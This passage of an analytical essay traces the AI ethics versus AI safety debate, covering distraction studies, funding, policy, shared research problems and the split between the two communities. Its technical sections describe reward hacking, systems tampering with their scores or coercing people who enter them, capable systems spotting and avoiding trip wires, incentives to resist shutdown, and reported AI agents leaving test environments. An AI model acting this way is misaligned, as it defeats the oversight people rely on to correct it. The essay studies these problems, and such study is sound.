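| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about catastrophe made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause one. In the seven rows on immediate risks, six effects are positive, although only one of those six is statistically significant. If the distraction argument were right about public opinion, all seven should be negative.

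The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The third experiment should be more reliable, because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, while those in the second rated only one of each kind. Its result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, based on a calculation from its P value. But it had no British participants, so nobody has checked whether the drop in the second experiment was partly a British reaction.

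In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity, and suggests that they weren't comparing the risks the way specialists do.

The article's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes and a co-author report in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the more careful claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

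The experiments provide little evidence about budgets or laws, because a participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both, and a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. The first two experiments included some ranking questions, which made participants choose between the risks, but the article's conclusion depends on the separate ratings.

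Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage. The participants were members of the public, but the critics were mostly worried about officials, funders and editors. A senator may care about biased hiring as much as ever and still spend the year on a bill about superintelligence because that is the subject people want to discuss.

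### News and searches

There is much less evidence about the media. Crawford and Calo gave no figures for their claim that hypothetical situations had dominated the debate. Hoes and Gilardi note that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, but that doesn't show how many stories about bias would have appeared without it, which nobody seems to have measured.

A comparison that Swoboda and colleagues rely on offers some indirect evidence from 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the burst of publicity about extinction that spring. Searches for most of the best-known critics and their organisations held steady or increased. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before, perhaps because journalists covering extinction risk needed sceptics to quote.

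Interest in AI of every kind was rising after the release of ChatGPT, so these increases might have been larger without the talk of extinction. The comparison used a statistical model to try to allow for this. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For most topics the model showed no clear effect. The model relies on the assumption that only general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so I would put little weight on its results.

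### Research money

The most concrete evidence on funding is the grants from two large American foundations to three small organisations concerned with present harms. The table compares those made before and after the spring of 2023.

| Foundation and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1,330,000 over three years |
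| Ford, to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1,000,000 over three years | $1,100,000 over two years |
| MacArthur, to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years |

All three grants grew, and the yearly value of the first nearly quadrupled. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say over how many years.

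So funding for the critics' organisations did not collapse immediately. But foundations take months to arrange a grant, and some of the 2023 grants may have been arranged before the publicity. Three organisations are also a tiny sample, and they are campaigning and research groups, whereas Crawford and Calo asked for a large programme of academic research on the effects of AI systems. Testing their claim would require comparing public and private research budgets for the two kinds of work over a decade, and I know of no such comparison.

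### Policy

In 2016, at least, superintelligence did not distract American officials from present harms, whatever its place in public debate. The White House report set the subject aside. Crawford and Calo had helped to organise the workshops behind the report, and their article appeared in the same week.

By 2023 officials took catastrophic risk more seriously, and the evidence from then on is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned the same month that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed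 one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Of its four round tables on risks, three were on subjects related to existential risk, and only one was on democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and domestic processes were the best place to address present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept this sort of explanation, and compare the event to a climate summit that discusses global warming before habitat loss. The explanation seems only partly right to me, since companies sell biased software across borders too.

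*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The relevant Lords committee still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", while allowing for some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that a waste of effort. One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Swoboda and colleagues also set a demanding standard by looking for proof that talk of existential risk caused each supposed effect,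 since such proof would be hard to find even if the critics were right. An executive order that addresses both sets of concerns is also weak evidence against distraction, because attention is scarcer when an agency has to decide which sections to enforce.

### Who sets the agenda

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. How likely an AI system is to escape human control depends on how engineers build and manage it. The question of who gains when a chief executive warns a senator about this concerns companies and governments. Whether the executive is sincere or exaggerating for profit doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Sætra and Danaher fear that if people confuse the two questions, nobody will manage short-term or long-term risks properly.

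Many critics would accept the distinction and say they object to the politics. Before governments evaluate risks, somebody decides which ones are worth evaluating, and AI companies have far more say in this than people refused loans by software. In Scientific American in 2023, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of publishing "pseudoscientific research reports" that point regulators towards imaginary scenarios. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related objection on behalf of poorer countries. Without dismissing existential risk, it asks why wealthy people in the global North should decide that this risk is the most important.

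The newest versions of the argument are more moderate about the long term. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously. They object to extreme optimism and extreme pessimism, which they think weaken the governance of AI.

At least one well-known critic has given up the argument that long-term concerns distract from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's study came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which the study had tested, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for policies, and didn't think either had occurred. Since the 2023 executive order, he said, the AI safety and AI ethics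 camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he was conceding a point, but it is still an impression. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats the effects on institutions, funding and regulators as open questions.

Better data might not end the dispute, because calling something a distraction assumes that it matters less. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5%. Someone who believes that figure could admit that talk of extinction takes some attention from biased lending and think that it should, while someone who puts the chance near zero will resent even a small diversion. They would have to agree on how large the risks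 are before they could agree on how much attention is too much.

The critics' point about agendas applies to the 2015 programme in one respect. Its drafters decided what counted as a present-day problem and left out discrimination. A funder relying on their list could have believed it covered present harms when it missed the one Crawford cared about most. However, there is no evidence that any funder turned down a study of biased software for this reason.

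## Can the same research serve present and future systems?

The technical half of the 2015 agenda rested on the claim that many failures of today's systems have the same causes as the failures people expect from far more capable ones, so understanding a present failure helps with future ones. If so, much less of the effort spent on one set of concerns is lost to the other than critics who feared dilution and critics who feared distraction assumed. Engineers can check the claim for each problem, and it holds well for some and hardly at all for others.

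### From spilled dirt to a tampered reward

The Future of Life Institute's priorities document describes a robot vacuum cleaner that repeatedly dumps its dirt and cleans it up again. Suppose the robot earns one point for every gram of dirt it picks up, in a room containing 100 grams. It earns 100 points if it cleans the room once and stops. If it collects the same dirt 20 times, it earns 2,000 points, but the floor is no cleaner. Every part of the robot is working properly, and better parts could make the problem worse, because a robot that learns faster would find the trick sooner.

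The fault is in the specification, the designer's statement of what the system should achieve. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark note that such faults are everywhere in software verification, where people often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that even if the designer rewards a clean floor instead, the robot needs some way of measuring cleanliness, and it can exploit that measure too. The table combines examples from both texts, ordered so that each repair leads to the next fault.

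| What earns the reward | How the robot can earn it without doing the job | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | It dumps the dirt and collects it again | Reward a clean floor |
| No mess in the camera's view | It turns off the camera or covers the mess | Ask a person to inspect the room |
| A person's approval after a quick look | It hides the mess under the rug | Inspect more thoroughly |
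| A score stored in a computer | It changes the score, or coerces the person who enters it | No reliable one |

Amodei and colleagues call tampering with the score "wireheading". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark expected it from very capable systems and compared it to Goodhart's law, the economists' rule that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

In all four rows, the designer makes the same basic mistake of rewarding something that usually goes with a clean room. The robot then finds a way to earn the reward without leaving the room clean. Some defences also apply to all four cases, such as combining several different measures so that no single trick satisfies all of them.

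Unlike the vacuum cleaner, which openly uses an action its designer gave it, a system that tampers with its score has to treat the equipment that calculates the score as another object it can act on. If a person enters the score, that person becomes part of the equipment, and the system has a reason to coerce or harm them.

The usual way of fixing faults may also stop working. Someone who sees a vacuum cleaner dumping dirt can change the reward and try again. For systems that are harder to watch, Amodei and colleagues suggest "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-designed system would leave alone. If the system exploits one, an alarm goes off and people stop it. But they warn that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while still doing harm in less obvious ways. Understanding why a fault occurs therefore carries over to future systems better than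 correcting it by trial and error does.

### The four technical headings

The vacuum cleaner example belongs under validity, where the short-term and long-term problems are closest. Russell and colleagues expected more powerful systems to make the same kinds of mistake, with worse consequences. A researcher who tests whether a car's concept of a pedestrian still works in a foreign city is studying a small version of the long-term question of whether a very capable system's concept of harm would still work in a radically new situation. But the long-term research on validity also includes the foundations of reasoning, such as how a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself. This research had few obvious uses in the products of 2015.

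Some verification research serves both present and future systems. Proofs about low-level software and hardware rule out whole classes of bugs for any AI that runs on them, however capable. If engineers can combine proofs about separate components into a proof about the whole, they can give some guarantees about very large systems.

Proofs about learning are weaker, typically showing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a system's error rate will be no higher than ε. Russell and colleagues point out that most assume unrealistically simple conditions, for instance that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Even then, a useful guarantee may require an impossibly large number of examples. This difficulty affects both self-driving cars and superintelligence, so progress on it would help with both. Systems that repeatedly modify themselves also face the problem with Gödel's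 theorem, which a car with fixed software doesn't have.

Short-term and long-term security problems involve different attackers, but some of the same tools can help with both. Software that detects unusual behaviour or searches programs for weaknesses can help to keep hackers out or to contain an AI system. The short-term work is easier to fund, because banks need protection from hackers now, whereas in 2015 hardly anyone needed to contain a machine more capable than its operators. That August, Open Philanthropy (2015) asked Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford whether some security research attracted little investment because it didn't matter yet, although it might matter a great deal once AI was more capable.

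The near-term and long-term control problems have little in common except the name. A self-driving car has to notice that it needs help and give its driver time to take over, but it has no incentive to keep control. The long-term problem is a system that has an incentive to avoid being switched off, and better dashboards won't remove that incentive.

Russell and colleagues describe two of their long-term topics as "distinctive": verifying systems that modify themselves, and the security problems of very capable systems, including attacks from within. They don't use the word for resistance to shutdown, but it would fit at least as well there, since none of their short-term topics resembles that problem.

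### Bridges and beyond

Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning, had given a fuller account of the overlap in June 2015, shortly before his project won a grant. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (Steinhardt, 2015), he asked whether AI deserves as much care as engineers give to a bridge, and whether it deserves more.

He thought that AI deserved at least as much care, even in the short term, and that machine learning didn't yet have the methods to provide it. Its models were hard to interpret and hard to divide into parts that engineers could check separately. They were also fragile. One program for labelling names in text was 92% accurate on one set of documents but only 58% on another that looked similar. Nobody had a practical way to predict when a model trained in one situation would work in another.

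He also tentatively concluded that AI deserved more care than a bridge. He considered only risks that could affect a large fraction of the world's population, such as cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment, dependence on systems that nobody understands, and a powerful system with too narrow a goal. A system that harmed a few people would be a legal liability, he wrote, but perhaps not a reason for a major effort. That threshold probably excludes most of the harms Crawford and Calo wrote about.

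He gave four reasons why the methods that work for bridges might fail for very capable AI:

1. A system that pursues goals can behave in many more ways than a bridge can, so its designers may not foresee what it will do.
2. It may learn so quickly that its abilities change before engineers can learn from their mistakes.
3. A bridge has only a few jobs, chiefly not falling down, whereas people will want AI to do a vast range of tasks.
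4. AI systems acquire knowledge more easily than values.

He considered the last difference fundamental. A robot with a wrong map can correct it after bumping into walls, but a robot with the wrong goal may never encounter anything that reveals the mistake.

Steinhardt then listed five kinds of research that people could start immediately. He wanted systems to learn values instead of relying on hand-written goals, and better theory for learning from unreliable evidence, because people's actions are a poor guide to their ideals. He also wanted ways to state formally what a system should do, ways to see how it reaches decisions, and studies of particular risks. Formal statements are hard to write even for ordinary products. For example, it's unclear what formal language could express the fact that a program transcribes speech almost perfectly.

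Steinhardt's argument is less vulnerable to the charge of dilution because it starts from long-term risks. He chose research that might reduce them, then observed that much of it would probably be useful sooner. A funder who starts from present-day products has to hope that the research will also help with long-term risks. Steinhardt's approach still requires somebody to check that each project would really help with the long-term risk, but that risk determines which projects are considered.

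Steinhardt had seen the appeal of the near-term framing earlier. According to MIRI's (2014) notes on his conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, he said he would explain AI safety to researchers by pointing to badly engineered systems and society's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, but said some people weren't excited about the framing.

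### Five problems for ordinary machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put a similar idea into a form that machine learning researchers could use. Its six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, another of the 2015 grant winners. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and used an office cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

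| Problem | What the designer got wrong or lacked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal leaves out things that matter | The robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | The robot can satisfy the goal without doing what the designer meant | The robot covers up a mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the work properly takes too much time | The robot can't ask about every object it might throw away |
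| Safe exploration | The robot learns by trying things, and some are dangerous | The robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The robot's training took place somewhere different | Habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory |

Amodei and colleagues thought that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios could lead to speculative, imprecise discussions. This position was useful in the summer of 2016. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and Baum for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalled that researchers at that year's White House meetings had often insisted that talks cover only short-term issues.

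But the problems weren't especially urgent for the products of the time. Olah's announcement on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented them as long-term questions that were minor for current systems and important for future ones. They were near-term mainly in the sense that researchers could begin experiments at once, for instance by training a simulated agent to move a block in a room full of vases without hitting any.

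The side effects problem shows how such an experiment can bear on more capable systems. A designer could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, using a distance d(s, s₀) between the room's present state, s, and its initial state, s₀. This gives the robot a reason not to break the vase, but also a reason to resist changes that people make. A small robot that keeps putting back a chair is a nuisance, but a very capable system with the same penalty might stop people from changing anything, perhaps including the system itself.

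Amodei and colleagues saw this fault and suggested comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. That helps, but doing nothing isn't always safe, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Researchers can find these problems with toy examples, years before anyone builds a system in which they are dangerous.

Jefftk's blog notes, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, record another reason for starting early. Amodei worried that AI would become good at predicting and acting before people became good at specifying complex goals. Poorly specified goals mainly limited what systems at the time could do. If people were still new to the problem when AI reached human level, they might lack the experience to get it right. This argument doesn't depend on current solutions working on future systems, because researchers also gain experience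 from solutions that fail.

A MIRI research agenda by Taylor and colleagues (2016) contains a useful test for the solutions themselves. They wanted methods that would still work on systems much more capable than any that existed, and rejected any method that depends on the system failing to discover a certain fact or think of a particular strategy. Some suggestions in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fail this test. One is to prevent a robot from understanding how people calculate its reward, which works only while the robot can't figure it out. Trip wires also fail, because they work only if the system doesn't discover them.

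Another suggestion is more likely to carry over to future systems. The robot could score its plans against its current goals before acting, so that a plan to replace the reward would get a bad score. This doesn't depend on the robot's ignorance, but the robot must predict the results of its plans accurately and its current goals must be good enough. The same list of near-term research topics therefore contained both work likely to carry over and work likely to become obsolete, and funders would have had to judge each method separately.

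The approach continued in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which organised the field's technical problems around withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment. Steinhardt and John Schulman, of OpenAI, worked on both this paper and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano later objected that people shouldn't judge alignment by its uses in chatbots, but he was concerned with the public's impression of this research and didn't deny that present and future systems have problems in common.

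### The economic and legal half

None of this explains why research on jobs and liability should be in the same programme. Forecasts of truckers' wages and technical work, such as proofs about a braking system or methods to stop a system from tampering with its reward, don't help each other. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on fairness, economics and policy but treated it as separate from their own.

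Steinhardt included unemployment in his list because AI might replace a large number of workers before governments could respond, and the sudden loss of jobs might destabilise societies around the world. Karnofsky gave job losses a lower priority and expected them to come gradually. They disagreed about the speed of automation, and neither man's argument requires economists and computer scientists to share methods. Steinhardt expected AI researchers to do some of the work on his list alone and to collaborate with economists and policy experts on the rest.

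Law has a closer connection to the technical work. In its discussion of autonomous weapons, the priorities document asks how to define "meaningful human control", and its section on control calls for technical work to maintain it. The document also suggests verifiability as one of the criteria for a good policy. A law requiring every powerful system to have an off switch would achieve little if the system could disable the switch or if inspectors couldn't test it. Engineers, for their part, can't decide how much control a society should demand. The two professions need each other's results, which is a reason for them to work together on particular problems like this one, but not much of a reason to add forecasts of the insurance market to the same agenda.

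Baum (2016) made an early version of his case for an alliance against building AI for its own sake. Such an alliance might unite an economist and an engineer politically, but they would still do different work.

### What "near" and "long" leave out

The labels cause some of the difficulty. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask four questions: how capable the AI is, and how long-lasting, certain and extreme its effects are. A single problem can be near-term on some of these questions and long-term on others.

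One of their examples is injustice caused by today's algorithms. Suppose that lending software refuses loans to people from poor neighbourhoods, and that their children inherit less wealth as a result. The software is near-term in capability but long-term in its effects, which could last for generations and might become irreversible. It falls somewhere in between on certainty if the refusals are well documented but the effect on the grandchildren is much less certain.

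The labels also obscure what people disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument had never assumed superhuman AI was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the disagreement was more about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now.

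Their four questions explain better than the two labels why people choose different problems. But they don't settle whether the same research can serve present and future systems, because that depends on the research methods. Researchers can use some of the same ideas to study the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner and the system that tampers with its reward, though the two differ greatly in capability and in the harm they could do. Privacy law and proofs about self-driving cars are both in the short-term half of the 2015 agenda but have almost no methods in common.

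Faster progress has made the labels "near-term" and "long-term" more confusing. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, noted that as late as 2021 people tended to expect the critical breakthrough in AI to be decades away, but that many estimates had since fallen below ten years. He proposed abandoning both labels because leading experts think that what is called long-term may happen this decade.

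### Verification and containment in 2026

Verification has advanced furthest since 2015, and AI did much of the work. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

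People can rely on a proof written by an AI without trusting the AI. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small separate program, which people have verified, checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid. The model can make any number of mistakes, but it has to keep trying until the proof passes.

The result still has the form that Russell and colleagues described in 2015, in which the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ if the environment satisfies assumptions φ. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. Here φ includes inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip and operating system. The requirement ψ is that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal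 check.

This ψ is unusually easy to write down, but a library for opening photographs could satisfy it and still turn every picture upside down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in people still needing help with those tasks. The vacuum cleaner supports their point, though, because the robot would still dump dirt on the floor even if Claude proved that its software will collect as much as possible.

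In 2015, researchers hoped that verifying ordinary software would help make advanced AI safe. Claude, itself an advanced AI, is now verifying ordinary software libraries in 2026, which may help contain other AI systems if engineers build the containers from verified code. But the proofs cover the libraries, not Claude's own behaviour, and they don't solve the problem of a system that modifies itself.

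Containment is no longer a long-term topic. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have left their test environments, and Euronews described the incidents as the first test of how the European Union will enforce its AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Formal investigations could begin as early as December (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

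Regulators need engineers to tell them how an agent escaped containment and whether better containment was feasible, and engineers need to know what the law requires of them. This is a stronger case for joining legal and technical work than any example in the priorities document, which does not cover it. Russell and colleagues listed containers as a long-term problem for computer scientists, and their section on law had no long-term part.

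## How did AI ethics and AI safety become separate communities?

People who study biased software and people who study the loss of human control over AI mostly publish in different places and get funding from different sources, and some of them distrust each other. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently begun a year of safety research at OpenAI, admitted that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who retells the story, thinks Aaronson exaggerated, though not as much as one would hope.

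The 2015 agenda included both near-term and long-term concerns, but the dates mostly don't support the idea that AI ethics and AI safety were an alliance that later split.

### Fairness research before and after Puerto Rico

On 12 December 2014, three weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop in Montreal on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. It was part of NIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014), NIPS's description of the workshop, presents it as a response to growing anxiety about machine learning in important decisions, such as those about jobs, healthcare and policing. The description cites a warning in a White House report from earlier that year that big data could harm people in ways beyond privacy.

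Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who spoke on the closing panel, wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else seemed interested. By 2014, people from law, computer science and policy were discussing them together. She had announced the workshop in *FATML and next Saturday’s Eric Garner protest* (2014), a blog post that also publicised a protest over Garner's death. Garner, a black man, had died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. One blog post can't establish the politics of a whole community, but the cautious organisers in Puerto Rico are unlikely to have advertised their conference this way.

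Russell, Dewey and Tegmark left discrimination out of the priorities document in January 2015, when the topic was new but not obscure.

In February 2018 this workshop and several similar ones grew into a two-day conference in New York, now called FAccT (for fairness, accountability and transparency). Benthall notes in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that it covered a wider range of subjects than the workshops had. The *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* include mathematical work on the trade-offs in making a classifier fair, and a study of gender stereotypes in Bollywood films. In the best-known paper, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

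Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery held the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans in February 2018. Its chairs were the economist Jason Furman, the law professor Gary Marchant, the philosopher Huw Price and the computer scientist Francesca Rossi.

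In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) treat FAccT and AIES as the two main venues for AI ethics. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and say researchers often discuss the latest safety work in preprints and on blogs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside universities. So by 2018, a student could enter either field without meeting anyone from the other.

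### Gebru's dismissal from Google

In December 2020 Google dismissed Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The two had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy and absorb prejudice from their training text, and warned that readers mistake their fluent output for understanding. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, though Gebru says it fired her.

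Google fired Mitchell two months later. The paper appeared at FAccT in March 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) at the end of that year.

The dismissal affected how people in AI ethics viewed AI companies' later promises about safety, even though this dispute had nothing to do with superintelligence. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Bristow and Thorburn, 2023) lists as a grievance that companies fired people for raising concerns about present harms, and that many of the same companies now invest heavily in alignment. To outsiders, such a company can appear to employ alignment researchers because it prefers their criticism to criticism about present harms.

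### The open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would check that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

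The letter also combined near-term and long-term concerns, in both its questions and its proposals. It asked whether to let machines fill the news with propaganda, to automate all jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and to risk losing control of civilisation. It proposed liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic media, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for technical safety research. It was much more explicit about long-term risks than the 2015 letter but, like that letter, left out discrimination.

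The opening sentence cites "extensive research" on the risks of AI. Its footnote lists "Stochastic Parrots" first, under Bender's name, and then Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A reader might take Bender, Gebru and Bostrom for allies.

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* rejected this on 31 March. It agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, which "Stochastic Parrots" had proposed in 2021. But it said that "fearmongering and AI hype" about powerful digital minds overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The statement's summary attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

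Mitchell also objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". That charge is a little unfair, because the letter mentions propaganda and jobs, but it is accurate for the harms Mitchell and Gebru had studied.

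Elon Musk had paid for most of the 2015 grants, but his money had also become a liability. News stories about the reply pointed out that his foundation was a major donor to the institute. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the foundation's 2021 gift at about €3.5 million, the largest from any listed donor.

The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It accepted that not all signatories agreed with it completely and said full consensus on such difficult questions wasn't possible. The 2015 letter had also depended on tolerating disagreement, but it had asked for research, which required no sacrifice from its signatories. A pause would have put some people's priorities ahead of others'.

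On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention any present harms from AI. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton.

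The Statement on AI Risk also brought together a coalition, but its organisers built it differently from the 2015 one. A signatory of the March letter commented under *Statement on AI Extinction* that an extremely simple statement made it easier to get a broad coalition on board, and was glad to see signatories including the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the philosopher David Chalmers. In Puerto Rico the organisers had avoided the word "extinction". Eight years later they could have used it without softening it with near-term topics, and researchers would still have signed.

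That summer the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science*. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argued that the technical agenda for AI safety couldn't settle how to hold companies accountable or how to govern such a powerful technology. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar defines in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as studying the risks of an AI system together with those of the social systems around it.

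Lazar and Nelson's response was friendlier than the reply to the March letter. They accepted safety as a goal but objected to letting one group define it. The question of who defines safety became more pressing that autumn, when governments adopted the word. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* notes that President Biden's order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, Britain's AI Safety Institute and an American safety consortium all appeared within days of each other.

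### Which explanations fit the dates?

No single explanation covers the whole period. Differences in training best explain why the two communities began separately, while a disagreement about power better explains the distrust after 2020. Competition for governments' attention fits the open quarrel of 2023.

Bristow and Thorburn trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics (building moral behaviour into machines), critical theory, and the social study of science. They trace the safety community to mid-century problems in control theory. One example is Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning, described in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that machines might come to dominate people. Many of the safety community's current members come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from a related online community devoted to clear reasoning.

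These groups also argue differently. Bristow and Thorburn relay a second-hand but believable story about safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI. The safety researchers considered this an ordinary question, but their hosts felt interrogated.

Different training can't fully explain the split, because lawyers and computer scientists worked together at the fairness workshops. The two communities also had computer science in common. The first fairness workshop was held at NIPS, and at the same conference a year later, Critch found that many researchers took AI safety seriously.

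*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways the safety community sustains itself: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research, and prize competitions. In a talk summarised in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed explained how these reinforce each other. When AI advances faster than forecast, for instance, the surprise helps recruit new researchers. They can find career advice on one website and discuss their work on another, where moderators admit only people they consider experts.

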